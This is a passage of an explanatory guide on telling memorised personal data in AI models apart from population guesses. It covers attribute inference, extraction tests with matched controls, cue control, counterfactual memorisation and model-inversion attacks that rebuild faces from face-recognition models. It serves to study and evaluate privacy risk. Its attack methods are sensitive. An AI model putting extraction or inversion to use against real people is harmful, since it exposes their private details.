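Follow-up tests suggest that the model had not memorised those patients. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, and 11 others became exposed. In a model trained with differential privacy, the white-box attack did about equally well on patients inside and outside the training data (49% and 48%). The model had learned how ethnicity relates to the other details in a hospital record, and an attacker who lacked this knowledge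 could get it from the model's weights. By the counterfactual test, these inferences are well-informed population guesses.

A positive accuracy gain does not prove memorisation, because a model trained on a vast amount of text may encode better population statistics than the person checking it has. A fairer baseline uses the same population statistics as the model. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) trains a second model with identical settings on separate data, so any consistent advantage of the first must come from its own training records. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses a less demanding version, a baseline attack that learns from separate records drawn from the same population. However, only a developer could train such a second model for ChatGPT, so outsiders have to rely on published statistics and invented names.

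### A test on 303 people's own names

Staufer and Morehouse's study, published in February 2026, shows how hard this comparison is with a commercial chatbot model. Each of the 303 participants entered their full name, chose three of 50 traits, gave the true values and judged GPT-4o's answers. Overall, 45% of its top answers were right.

| Trait | People who chose it | Top answer right | Had seen it or put it online |
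|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Handedness | 17 | 6% | 0% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The paper's main finding is that GPT-4o could produce 11 traits with at least 60% accuracy. Those 11 include the number of people killed and awards received, which only three people checked. The scores of zero are just as uncertain, because no right answers in nine tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%.

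Sexual orientation sounds like the most intrusive of the traits tested, and GPT-4o got it right for 51 of 61 people. The paper gives no base rate, but if 90% of people like the participants are heterosexual, always answering "heterosexual" would be right for about 55 of the 61, and GPT-4o would be about 6 percentage points less accurate than that. If the share were 80%, GPT-4o would be about 4 points more accurate, but with only 61 people chance alone could easily produce that difference. GPT-4o's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%, so the result would be clear evidence that it does more than name the majority only if fewer than about 72% of comparable people were heterosexual. The participants also chose which traits to test, and those who picked this one may differ from the rest.

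Handedness shows that a model can do far worse than the best guess from population statistics. Roughly nine in ten people are right-handed, yet GPT-4o gave the correct answer for one participant in 17. Many of the models in the study tended to answer "ambidextrous".

The 4% for dates of birth is more surprising than the 84% for sexual orientation when each is compared with its base rate. Blind guessing for 44 people would produce about 0.001 correct dates on average, and GPT-4o got two. But the tool put the first two characters of the true answer into some of its prompts, which for a date may be the day of the month. It also often shortened dates to their first part, so a participant may have accepted a matching day or year as correct. The two correct dates could come from memorisation, but the study's results can't confirm this.

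#### The check on minority traits

Staufer and Morehouse considered whether GPT-4o was just guessing the most common value. They reasoned that it would then do well on brown eyes and badly on blue ones. They looked at gender, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour, and found that accuracy stayed fairly high even for the less common values. They call the check exploratory because some values came up for only one person, and they accept that clues in people's names may have contributed to the accuracy.

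The check counts against a model that gives everyone the same answer. However, a model that links Swedish names with blue eyes would pass it without any information about a particular Swede.

The two-letter cue is a bigger problem. GPT-4o was given fragments to complete, such as "eye color is bl", with the true pair of letters mixed in with 20 random ones. According to the paper, every random pair contains at least one vowel. "Bl", "br" and "gr" contain none, so "bl" could appear only if the participant's own answer began with those letters. Even a model that knew nothing about the participants would have been given "bl" to complete for a blue-eyed participant and "br" for a brown-eyed one. The cue is nearly as strong for gender, because there are 235 possible random pairs and "fe" would appear by chance in only about one set in 12.

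The cue could produce high accuracy on minority traits without any memorisation, and the paper doesn't list this as a limitation. The cue did not reveal the right answer for every trait, since GPT-4o got height wrong for all 47 people who tested that trait. A better check would use the same set of letter pairs for every participant, or run invented people with assigned eye colours through the same prompts.

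#### Names and online traces

The comparison between participants points mostly to guessing. GPT-4o was much more accurate for people who thought their name revealed their background, as one would expect if it was working from names. It was slightly less accurate for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common ones (50.0%), although a rare name should make it easier to link a person to their own records.

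Staufer and Morehouse see one sign of memorisation in the accuracy figures, which were 60.8% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. But the two groups contain different kinds of detail. Sex is both widely posted and easy to guess, which raises the online figure. Occupation is a better test because it is widely posted but hard to guess, and GPT-4o got it right for only two people out of 30. It got the number of killings right in seven of eight cases, although no participant had seen theirs online. Comparing posted and unposted details of the same kind would give stronger evidence, but it would need a larger sample.

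#### How participants reacted

Participants called only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, were unsure about 9%, and did not object to the other 87%. Even when the answer was correct, they called only 5% a violation. The most common reaction was "neutral", at 68%, followed by confusion at 11% and surprise at 9%. Sexual orientation bothered people more than most traits, with six of the 61 calling the output a violation.

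These figures partly reflect what people chose to look at. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone number, residence and medical condition caused the most concern, but fewer than 3% of the participants in the main test chose phone number or medical condition. 72% still wanted chatbots to erase or correct the personal data they generate. These reactions don't show whether a correct guess from population statistics wrongs anyone.

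### Subtracting the average person

Staufer and Morehouse's tool grew out of WikiMem, a test that Staufer built to correct for guessing automatically. It needs a model that reveals the probabilities of its tokens. For a sentence such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist", it calculates the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the sentence, which is lower when the model finds the words more probable. It then repeats the calculation with "this person" in place of the name, and with scrambled lookalikes such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". The score of a value is

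[NLL(this person) − NLL(name)] − α × average of [NLL(this person) − NLL(lookalike)]

The first bracket removes what the model would predict for anybody, and the second removes what it would predict for anyone with a similar name. Staufer sets α to 1. The two "this person" terms then cancel, which leaves

average NLL(lookalike) − NLL(name)

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the sentence's probability with the real name to its typical probability with a lookalike. At this setting, the correction depends only on the lookalikes, not on the generic person.

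WikiMem counts a fact as memorised if the true value scores higher than 100 alternatives. For Llama 3.1-8B, this happened in 38.8% of tests on well-known people and 22.4% of tests on lesser-known people. Everyone tested had an entry in the public database Wikidata. The score already discounts much of what could be guessed from a name, so the gap between the two groups is better evidence of memorisation than raw accuracy would be.

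The rate for sex or gender was very low, and fell almost to zero in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. A good correction for guessing should produce a low score here, because "Jane Eod" suggests a woman about as strongly as "Jane Doe" does, so subtracting one from the other leaves little. This is a simpler explanation than safety training, which Staufer suggests was responsible, and the rate was low before that training too.

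The tool for commercial models subtracts only a generic-person baseline. On the same Llama model, under 6% of sex or gender prompts counted as memorised with WikiMem, compared with 54% with the tool's method. Dropping the lookalikes and adding the two-letter cue could both have contributed to the increase. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that this baseline cannot separate data about one person from a generalisation over many similar people.

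### How the reference population changes the answer

The Texas data shows how a badly chosen population can create an apparent leak. Jayaraman and Evans repeated their test with an attacker whose 5,000 known records came only from the 266 hospitals with the fewest patients, where about 19% of patients were Hispanic. Imputation's precision fell from 62% to 44%, while the white-box attack alone stayed at 49%. The attack's 5-point lead over this baseline makes the model seem to leak something, but the same attack on the same model is 13 points worse than imputation from the right population.

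A reference population can also be too narrow. Suppose a chatbot, given only a name, correctly states that a man is a nurse. An investigator who knows that he works at a certain hospital finds that 60% of its staff are nurses, and dismisses the claim as an easy guess. But the prompt didn't mention the hospital. If the chatbot had that information anyway, it had information about him, which the comparison was meant to detect but missed. The reference population should be defined only by traits that the prompt, the earlier conversation or a search supplied.

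*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) recounts a dispute over the 2010 US census that raised the same issue. John Abowd of the Census Bureau argued that the published tables left the population highly vulnerable, because an attack could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population and re-identify 17%. Ruggles and Van Riper compared the attack with one kind of baseline, a random reconstruction. Another baseline, meant for attribute inference, assigns people the majority race or ethnicity. The attack showed no vulnerability when measured against this second baseline.

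That result undermines the headline figure, but it doesn't show that everyone was safe. Someone who always guesses the majority group is wrong about every member of a minority, so an attack could have the same average accuracy and still expose some minority residents. Precision on those residents would have been more useful to compare, as it was for the Hispanic patients in Texas.

Someone checking a single claim can calculate its likelihood ratio using two populations, the narrowest one the prompt justifies and a broader one. The choice of population hardly matters for a correct date of birth if the ratio is still in the hundreds after allowing for a birth year in the prompt. But if a claim looks impressive only against the general population, as with Jane Doe's sex, a guess is enough to explain it.

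## Testing whether a detail was memorised from training data

If population statistics can't explain a correct claim, the model may have memorised it. The obvious check is to look for the detail in the training data, or on a web page that was probably part of it. Finding the detail there shows that the model could have memorised it, but the model might have produced the same words without training on that text, because they were easy to predict or the prompt revealed them.

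Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, show that exact reproduction of training text isn't always evidence of memorisation. They told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public, to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from that data, and it reproduced 70.1% of them exactly. It did the same for 70.6% of 3,000 articles published after its training data ended. The prompt contained the text in both cases, so the model only had to copy it.

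In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues used a slightly looser version on Meta's Llama 2 13B and found such a prompt for the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which Llama 2 couldn't have memorised because its training had ended years earlier. That prompt was one token shorter than the remark and contained several of its words. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

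A model can output a text without having memorised it, and research on extraction has faced this problem from the start. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to output pieces of its training data, including personal information. They found no easy way to define extraction that excluded asking a model to repeat a text, so they ruled out such prompts. Nasr and colleagues extended extraction to commercial models such as ChatGPT in 2023. Some later studies also tried their own extraction procedures on unseen text, but only as an informal check, with no rule for how much better a model must do on its training data.

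### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues turn this check into a rule, which they call a *matched comparison*. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model memorised Jane Doe's date of birth. The *candidate* is the text being tested, here "Jane Doe was born on" followed by her true date of birth. The *controls* are comparable texts that the model cannot have memorised. If the candidate is a Wikipedia article, the controls can be articles newer than the training data. For Jane, the investigator could invent 999 people with similar names and write the same sentence about each, keeping Jane's date.

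A single procedure then gives every text a score, usually the probability that the model assigns to it. The model, the settings and the wording of the prompt must be the same for the candidate and the controls. With N controls, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The investigator chooses an acceptable error rate beforehand, say 1%, and claims memorisation only if p is at or below that rate. If six of the 999 invented people score at least as high as Jane, p is 7/1,000, or 0.7%, and the investigator can claim memorisation. If ten do, p is 1.1%, and the investigator makes no claim. Jane's score must therefore be strictly higher than the tenth-highest control score.

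The reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works. If the model had no information about Jane, her name would be like any of the invented ones, and her score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Ten of those places lead to a claim, so the chance of a false claim would be 1%. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 50 controls, p can't be lower than 1/51, or about 2%, so no candidate could pass at 1%.

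A p-value of 0.7% means that the model would do this well at most 0.7% of the time on a text that wasn't in its training data. It isn't the chance that the model guessed, which also depends on how plausible memorisation was before the test, as with the likelihood ratio.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the controls. If the invented names look odd and the model gives them unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and the investigator will make too many false claims of memorisation. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss real memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 control passages from new Wikipedia articles contained text from the training data. Removing these 12 raised the share of passages that counted as memorised at their strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

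Researchers also disagree about which texts count as unseen. Liu and colleagues (2025) and Morris and colleagues argue that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models can complete some texts word for word without being explicitly trained on them. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-copies of training text from its supposedly unseen texts. For questions about people, near-copies should count as seen. A model that learned Jane's date of birth from one website has memorised it, even if the investigator tests the model with wording from another website.

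### Short matches and long ones

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue with the most probable token at every step.

| Length of ending | Training passages completed exactly | False-positive floor |
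|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags passages outside the model's training data. For the short endings, it is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate of 7.54%. A study without controls would have attributed that whole rate to memorisation. For the long endings, the floor is close to zero, and even that figure comes from a single control that turned out to contain training text.

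Using probabilities instead of exact matches makes the difference clearer. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending counts as memorised only if the model gives it a probability above 95%. A 50-token ending needs a probability of only about 1 in 110,000, because the model almost never gives an unseen ending of that length such a high probability. After subtracting the error rate, Cooper and colleagues found memorisation in 2.64% of the long endings and 1.06% of the short ones.

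Most personal details are only a few tokens long, but a short detail can still be strong evidence of memorisation if it is hard to predict. Long texts are better evidence only because they are harder to predict. Many short Wikipedia endings are easy to guess because they complete a stock phrase or a name that has already begun. Ordinary language gives no clue to a particular ten-digit account number, so an exact match on one is strong evidence, while a match on a home town is weak evidence.

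A memorised text may also be very unlikely to appear in an answer. If each attempt produces it with probability *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. This comparison has no guaranteed error rate, because passages from one book are not independent samples. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. For some of the books they tested, a passage could count as memorised even if the model was so unlikely to produce it that doing so would take longer than the age of the universe. The difference between what a model has memorised and what it is likely to produce matters little to someone who already has the output, but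 more to someone who wants to know what else the model might reveal about them.

### What a failed test leaves open

If Jane's date fails the test, the model may still have memorised it. A different prompt might produce it, and a chatbot trained to refuse questions about private people wouldn't give the date even if it had memorised it. The matched comparison limits false claims of memorisation but doesn't show how many real cases it misses.

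Exact matching causes some of these misses. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of completing a passage exactly, but a slightly different version was a little more probable, so a test that checked only the most probable continuation would have recorded a failure. The exact version and two close variants had a combined probability of 35.8%. Allowing small differences also raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

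For a date of birth, the investigator should accept "3 July 1984", "July 3rd, 1984" and "03/07/84" as the same answer. The same matching rule must apply to the controls, because looser matching also makes a correct guess more likely.

### Testing many people at once

The 1% error rate applies to each test separately. If an investigator tests 1,000 people and the model has memorised nothing about any of them, about ten will pass. If the model has memorised the details of five others and the test detects all five, about two-thirds of the people who pass will be false positives. With 100 people and no memorisation, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63% if the tests are independent.

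The simplest remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of tests. For 100 people, each p-value would then have to be at most 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 controls. A less demanding method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of claims that are false. To keep that share to 10% for 100 people, the investigator ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no higher than 0.1% times its rank, and passes everyone up to that rank.

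If the same controls are used for everyone and happen to score low, the threshold will be too low for every person tested. Cooper and colleagues calculated that, with 5,000 controls and a target error rate of 0.1%, the true rate exceeds the target for 44% of possible control sets but stays below 0.18% for 95% of them.

Someone investigating a single biography can mistake a lucky guess for memorisation by testing twenty claims and reporting only the one that passes, or by trying twenty prompts on the real name and only one on the controls. People also tend to investigate claims that are strikingly correct, which favours lucky guesses. A claim chosen for that reason therefore needs a stricter threshold than one picked at random.

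### Cues in the prompt

Many personal details are easy to work out from others. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that earlier studies often mistook this for memorisation. They measure how much of a detail the prompt already gives away:

overlap = length of the longest string that the prompt and the detail share / length of the detail

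The overlap measure ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an e-mail address, overlap with the prompt is calculated separately for the part before the @ and for the domain without its ending, then averaged, weighted by length. Suppose the prompt is "name: Anna Berg, email:" and her address is her full name at gmail.com. The prompt contains all eight letters of "annaberg", and the word "email" supplies four of the five letters of "gmail", so the overlap is 12/13, or 0.92. If the part before the @ were "kestrel82", the overlap would fall to 5/14, or 0.36. *Cue control* means counting successes only where the overlap is below a chosen limit.

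Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, all trained on a public collection of web pages called mC4. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, correctly completed 527 e-mail addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%) when given the 100 tokens before each one. The details it completed correctly had an average overlap with the prompt of 0.90 for addresses and 0.85 for phone numbers, compared with 0.50 and 0.18 for the failures. Among details with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two.

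In another test, the prompt gave only the person's name, or the name and phone number, and the model rarely gave the correct e-mail address. Across both kinds of prompt, it gave 172 correct addresses, of which 143 were Gmail addresses, most close to the person's name. Luo and colleagues also tested 16,826 examples whose details were absent from the training data, and the success rate rose with overlap in almost the same way as for training examples. This is their best evidence because it directly compares seen and unseen details.

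The study's conclusion that memorisation is close to absent is somewhat stronger than the method supports. When the overlap is high, a correct answer could come from either guessing or memorisation. The formula can also miss cues. If Anna Berg puts her surname first, the longest string that "berganna" shares with the prompt is four letters, so this part of her address gets an overlap of only 0.5, although it is almost as easy to guess as "annaberg". An average success rate "close to zero" also hides a few exceptions. In the detailed results, mGPT3-13B got one English phone number right with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number right with 0.33, which are among the most likely cases of memorisation in the study.

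The researchers also asked for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone. By their count, mGPT3-13B produced 2,074 real numbers, a success rate of 0.28%, which they consider negligible. They don't compare this with random numbers in the same format. In a country with short phone numbers, many random numbers would also belong to somebody, so a match alone can't show whether the model memorised a number.

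A correct detail is stronger evidence of memorisation when nobody could have guessed it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-2 model that had never seen the e-mail addresses of 100 people. It still got 13 right, because the addresses closely followed the names. When the part before the @ was a random string of 12 characters, a model that had not seen the addresses got none right. The paper reports a similar contrast in models that had learned such addresses and then mostly stopped giving them after training on other text. After further training on model-generated guesses, these models got 61.3% of guessable addresses right and 2.0% of random ones. Li and colleagues present this second contrast as descriptive, because they trained the models separately. If an investigator can choose which detail to test, a customer number or an unusual username is a better choice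 than an address based on a name.

### Why two studies of leaked details disagree

A month after Luo and colleagues' paper, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reported much more repetition of personal details. The study used 483 hand-checked details from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Given up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail, Pythia-6.9b, a model trained on the Pile, repeated 13.6% of the details exactly.

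| | mGPT3-13B | Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | mC4, many languages | The Pile, mostly English |
| Details tested | About 49,000 e-mail addresses and a similar number of phone numbers | 483 in total |
| Text given before each detail | 100 tokens | Up to 80 tokens |
| E-mail addresses repeated | 1.08% | 19.6% |
| Phone numbers repeated | 0.23% | 3.3%, or 4.9% with country code |
| IP addresses repeated | Not tested | 14.2% |
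| Check for cues | Yes | No |
| Comparison with unseen details | Yes | No |

Cue control doesn't explain the gap, because the figures for mGPT3-13B include the cases with high overlap. The two studies also use similar definitions, since both count exact repetition in the most probable continuation. Luo and colleagues stopped each answer after 15 tokens, which may have cut off some long addresses, but most phone numbers would fit. The phone figures for Pythia come from only six correct answers out of about 142, so the true rate could be as low as 1.6%, which is still about seven times mGPT3-13B's rate.

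Based on size alone, we would expect the opposite result, since mGPT3-13B has nearly twice as many parameters. But it was trained on 61 languages, which may have left less capacity for details about any one person. The training data probably matter too. Luo and colleagues chose passages with an e-mail address, a phone number and a name that clearly belonged to the address. Subramani and colleagues sampled from five kinds of text, including academic papers and internet pages. Details in such a mixture may recur more often, and earlier research links repetition to memorisation, but Subramani and colleagues didn't count how often each detail appeared. Differences in models and data are the most likely explanation, although neither study isolates their effects.

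Subramani and colleagues found that larger models repeat more details, from 2.7% for the smallest to 13.6% for the largest, but how much of this is memorisation is unknown, because larger models are also better at copying and guessing. In a server log or a mailing list, the same address may appear a few lines earlier, within the 80 tokens that the model received, so the model could copy it from there. When the prompt was cut to 10 tokens, the average similarity between the output and the true detail was still 0.34, where 1 is an exact match, but a shared ".com" or area code also raises this score.

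Luo and colleagues report that a new test of GPT-J, another model trained on the Pile, supported their view. The test used e-mails from the former energy company Enron, where addresses often follow names. A more direct check would be to calculate the overlap for the 483 details and run the same test on similar documents written after the Pile was complete. Both Pythia and the Pile are public, so other researchers could do this.

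### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct way to find out whether a document made a difference is to train models with and without it. Zhang and colleagues defined *counterfactual memorisation* in 2023 as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

The averages are taken over several models because training involves chance. Suppose models trained with Anna Berg's contact page give her e-mail address correctly 80% of the time, and models trained without it do so 70% of the time. The page accounts for 10 percentage points, and the rest comes from guessing or other pages. If her address were a random string that appeared nowhere else, the rate without the page would be close to zero, and the page would account for nearly all of the 80 points.

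This definition follows the logic of the counterfactual test, but researchers change the training data instead of the fact. The result depends on which documents they remove. If fifty websites carry the same biography and researchers remove one copy, the model's accuracy may hardly change, even though it learned the biography from training data. To find out whether a model memorised information about a person, they would have to remove every document that contains it.

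Training a large model even once is expensive. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, therefore propose a test that needs no retraining. For a passage made of a beginning *b* and an ending *e*, they calculate

P(e | b) / P(e)

The test splits a passage into a beginning, b, and an ending, e. P(e | b) is the model's probability of the ending after its real beginning, and P(e) is the average probability of the ending after thousands of unrelated beginnings sampled from the training data. The passage counts as memorised if both P(e | b) and the ratio P(e | b) / P(e) exceed set thresholds.

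Suppose a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" 20% of the time. If "John Doe" has an average probability of 5% after unrelated text, the ratio of the two probabilities is only 4, and the name is just common. If the average is 0.005%, the ratio is 4,000, and something about this beginning must make the name more likely.

Tiwari and colleagues trained small models with and without each of 50 passages and found a correlation of 0.71 between the ratio and counterfactual memorisation. That is strong enough to rank passages but not to decide firmly whether a particular one was memorised. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that a simple probability test would classify as memorised failed the stricter test. The share was about 40% even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data. These figures depend on the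 threshold for the ratio, which Tiwari and colleagues set using examples that are easy to predict. Setting the threshold this way doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, as the matched comparison does.

The ratio is also less reliable for personal details because it corrects for endings that are common everywhere, but not for endings that can be guessed from the prompt. An address made from Anna Berg's name is extremely improbable after unrelated text but fairly probable after her name, so its ratio would be very high even if the model had never seen it. Cue control or invented names would show that the model might have guessed the address.

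### When the training data are secret

Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial chatbots, so an outsider usually can't look up a detail or retrain the model. Tools for detecting whether a text was in the training data are unlikely to help. Luo and colleagues tried eight such methods on passages containing e-mail addresses. For mGPT3-13B, nearly all the results were between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

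Someone without access to the training data can still run a matched comparison, using controls the model can't have seen, such as invented people or facts that first appeared after its training data ended. The tester should turn off web search and memory, start a new conversation for each question, and keep hints about the answer out of the prompt.

When a chatbot returns only text and no probabilities, as many do, the outsider can ask each question repeatedly and use the share of answers that contain the true value as the score. With 99 controls and 100 repetitions, this takes 10,000 questions, and the real person passes at 1% only by scoring higher than every control. To test Holmen's home town, the outsider would invent 99 Norwegian men as controls and count how often the chatbot names Trondheim for each man. If it named Trondheim in 90 of 100 answers about Holmen and in no more than 30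 for any control, p would be 1%, which is good evidence that the model has information tied to his name. If it named Trondheim in 20 answers about Holmen and about as often for the controls, the test would give no such evidence.

The information could still be about a namesake, so it's worth searching for public pages from before the training data ended. A page with Holmen's name and home town would make memorisation more plausible, though it wouldn't show that the company trained on that page. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence against memorisation, because a page may have since disappeared.

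These tests must use the same version of the model that produced the output, so anyone who finds a worrying claim should run them before the company replaces that version.

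## Judging reconstructed faces and sharpened images

The evidence may support some parts of a reconstructed face better than others. Suppose software turns a photograph of a masked man into a picture of his whole face. The eyes and forehead come from the photograph, the chin is a guess based on other people's chins, and a scar on the chin would be a fabrication. All of these look equally sharp, so the viewer can't tell which came from the photograph.

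Software can also produce a face without any photograph of the person to start from, by working backwards from a trained model.

### How model inversion builds a face

*Model inversion* uses a trained model to reconstruct an input, such as a face, that represents a person in its training data. Fredrikson and colleagues applied it to face recognition in 2015. The type of model they attacked takes a picture and returns a score for each person on a fixed list. The attacker picks a name, starts from some image and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect that name's score. The attacker then adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the score, and repeats the calculation and adjustment many times.

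In *SoK*, a 2025 review of reconstruction attacks (a different paper from the study of synthetic tables), Wen, Liu and colleagues report that the search ends at a high-scoring picture near its starting point, so the result depends heavily on where it starts. The method recovered small grey faces from simple models but works badly on deep networks and colour photographs. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), Peng, Han and colleagues explain that realistic pictures are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and that the search usually leaves that part.

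In 2020, Zhang and colleagues solved this with an image generator trained on public photographs of other people. The generator G turns a list of numbers, w, into a realistic face, G(w), and the attacker adjusts w instead of the pixels. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form of the search:

w\* = arg min [ −log P_T(y | G(w)) + λ L_prior(w) ]

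P_T(y | G(w)) is the probability that the target model T assigns to person y when it receives the generated face. The *identity loss*, −log P_T, falls from 4.6 to 0.01 as that probability rises from 1% to 99%. L_prior is the *prior loss*, which is high when the face looks implausible, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Only the identity loss depends on the person. It pushes the picture towards the features the target model uses to distinguish this person from the others on its list, perhaps the brow and nose. The generator supplies the rest, such as skin texture, teeth and lighting, from what it learned about other people's faces, and the prior loss keeps the search among faces like those.

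The target model's guidance is also noisy. At each step, Peng and colleagues compared the pixel changes it called for with the changes the generator could make. For models trained in the usual way, the overlap was only slightly larger than for random changes. Attacks worked better on models they trained to have a larger overlap.

A face reconstructed by inversion may be an average of photographs. According to the review by Wen and colleagues, some researchers argue that inversion recovers only one representative picture per class. In a face-recognition model, each class is one person, so a blend of her photographs could still identify her. If the classes are "smiling" and "not smiling", the blend mixes different people's faces and doesn't show any one of them.

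The result may also be a realistic image of a stranger who shares with the person only the few features that the target model relies on. This error is harder to notice because the image looks like a photograph of someone.

### Why a second classifier is a poor judge

Almost all recent studies check their reconstructions with a second classifier, trained to identify the same people from the same private photographs. An attack counts as a success if this classifier matches the reconstruction to the right person. Several attacks succeed more than 90% of the time on this measure.

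Ho and colleagues argue that the second classifier shares the target model's blind spots. Both models learned the same task from the same pictures, so they may depend on the same patterns, including some that people don't notice. A search that rewards only a high score from one model can find such patterns, and they may then fool the other. The result is a *Type I adversarial example*, a picture that looks very different to people but keeps its label:

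T(x_r) = T(x_y) = y, but f(x_r) ≠ f(x_y)

Here x_y is a real photograph of the person, x_r is the reconstruction, and f is an ideal judge of identity. The paper presents it as a finding that failed reconstructions match this definition, but the match follows from the definition's wording. Any wrongly accepted picture fits the formula, even an ordinary photograph of a lookalike.

The better evidence comes from an experiment by Ho and colleagues. They collected reconstructions that the target model accepted but that Google's Gemini 2.0, their stand-in for the ideal judge, classified as not resembling the person. They gave these to second classifiers. As a control, they took the same number of ordinary photographs of strangers and paired each with a random name from the list.

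| Private photographs | Second classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Strangers' photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89% | 0.9% |
| FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74% | 0.2% |
| CelebA | FaceNet112 | 98% | 0.0% |

The control is easy to pass. FaceScrub contains 530 people, so a randomly chosen name would match a classifier's answer about 0.2% of the time, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The strangers' photographs also didn't come from a search for pictures that the target model accepts. A stricter control would use real photographs of strangers whom the target model mistakes for the person. If the second classifier rejected most of those, hidden patterns would be a much better explanation than ordinary resemblance. The scoring fails under either explanation, because it accepts most of the pictures it should reject.

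#### Results across 27 set-ups

Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison with 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. In the 23 without a defence against inversion, the second classifier accepted between 41% and 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, with a median of 78%. In the four with a defence, it accepted between 15% and 41%.

A likelihood ratio shows how little evidence a pass provides. The ratio is the second classifier's acceptance rate for pictures Gemini accepted, divided by its acceptance rate for pictures Gemini rejected.

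| Attack and conditions | Gemini accepts | Second classifier accepts | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, generator trained on Flickr photographs | 28% | 91% | 1.05 |
| PLGMI, generator trained on celebrity photographs | 74% | 99% | 0.99 |
| IFGMI, generator trained on portraits in art | 1.6% | 73% | 1.26 |
| KEDMI, generator trained on Flickr photographs | 38% | 42% | 1.07 |
| PPA, target model defended by label smoothing | 11% | 17% | 2.06 |

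In the PLGMI row, the second classifier accepted nearly everything, so passing it is not evidence of resemblance. By Gemini's count, 74% of that attack's pictures still resembled the right person, so an attack can be harmful even when the method used to score it is bad. The highest success rate in any set-up, again by Gemini's count, was just under 80%.

#### How good a judge Gemini is

Gemini did well on real photographs from FaceScrub, where it recognised the same person in 94% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 4% of non-matching pairs. It was less reliable on reconstructions. Ho and colleagues had four people look at each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people accepted, but also 23% of those that people rejected. Ho and colleagues give this false acceptance rate as 15% elsewhere in the paper, without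 explaining the difference.

This matters most where few reconstructions succeed. In the first row of the table, Gemini accepted 28.4%. If its error rates on the human-checked sample held there, the true share s would satisfy

0.952 s + 0.229 (1 − s) = 0.284

which gives about 8%. With the lower false acceptance rate of 15%, the answer is about 17%. These are rough figures, because the error rate clearly varies between set-ups. Gemini accepted only 1.6% of the reconstructions based on portraits in art, so it can't have wrongly accepted 15% of those.

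By human judgement, the second classifier wrongly accepted 44% of pictures, well below the median of 78% implied by Gemini's verdicts. The human-checked sample left out pictures that people disagreed about and covered fewer set-ups, which may explain some of the gap. The classifier is clearly too lenient, but the size of its error is less certain than the 27 results suggest.

Gemini's verdicts were at least stable. A newer version accepted 29.1%, compared with 28.4% for the older one, and rewording the question changed the rate by about three percentage points.

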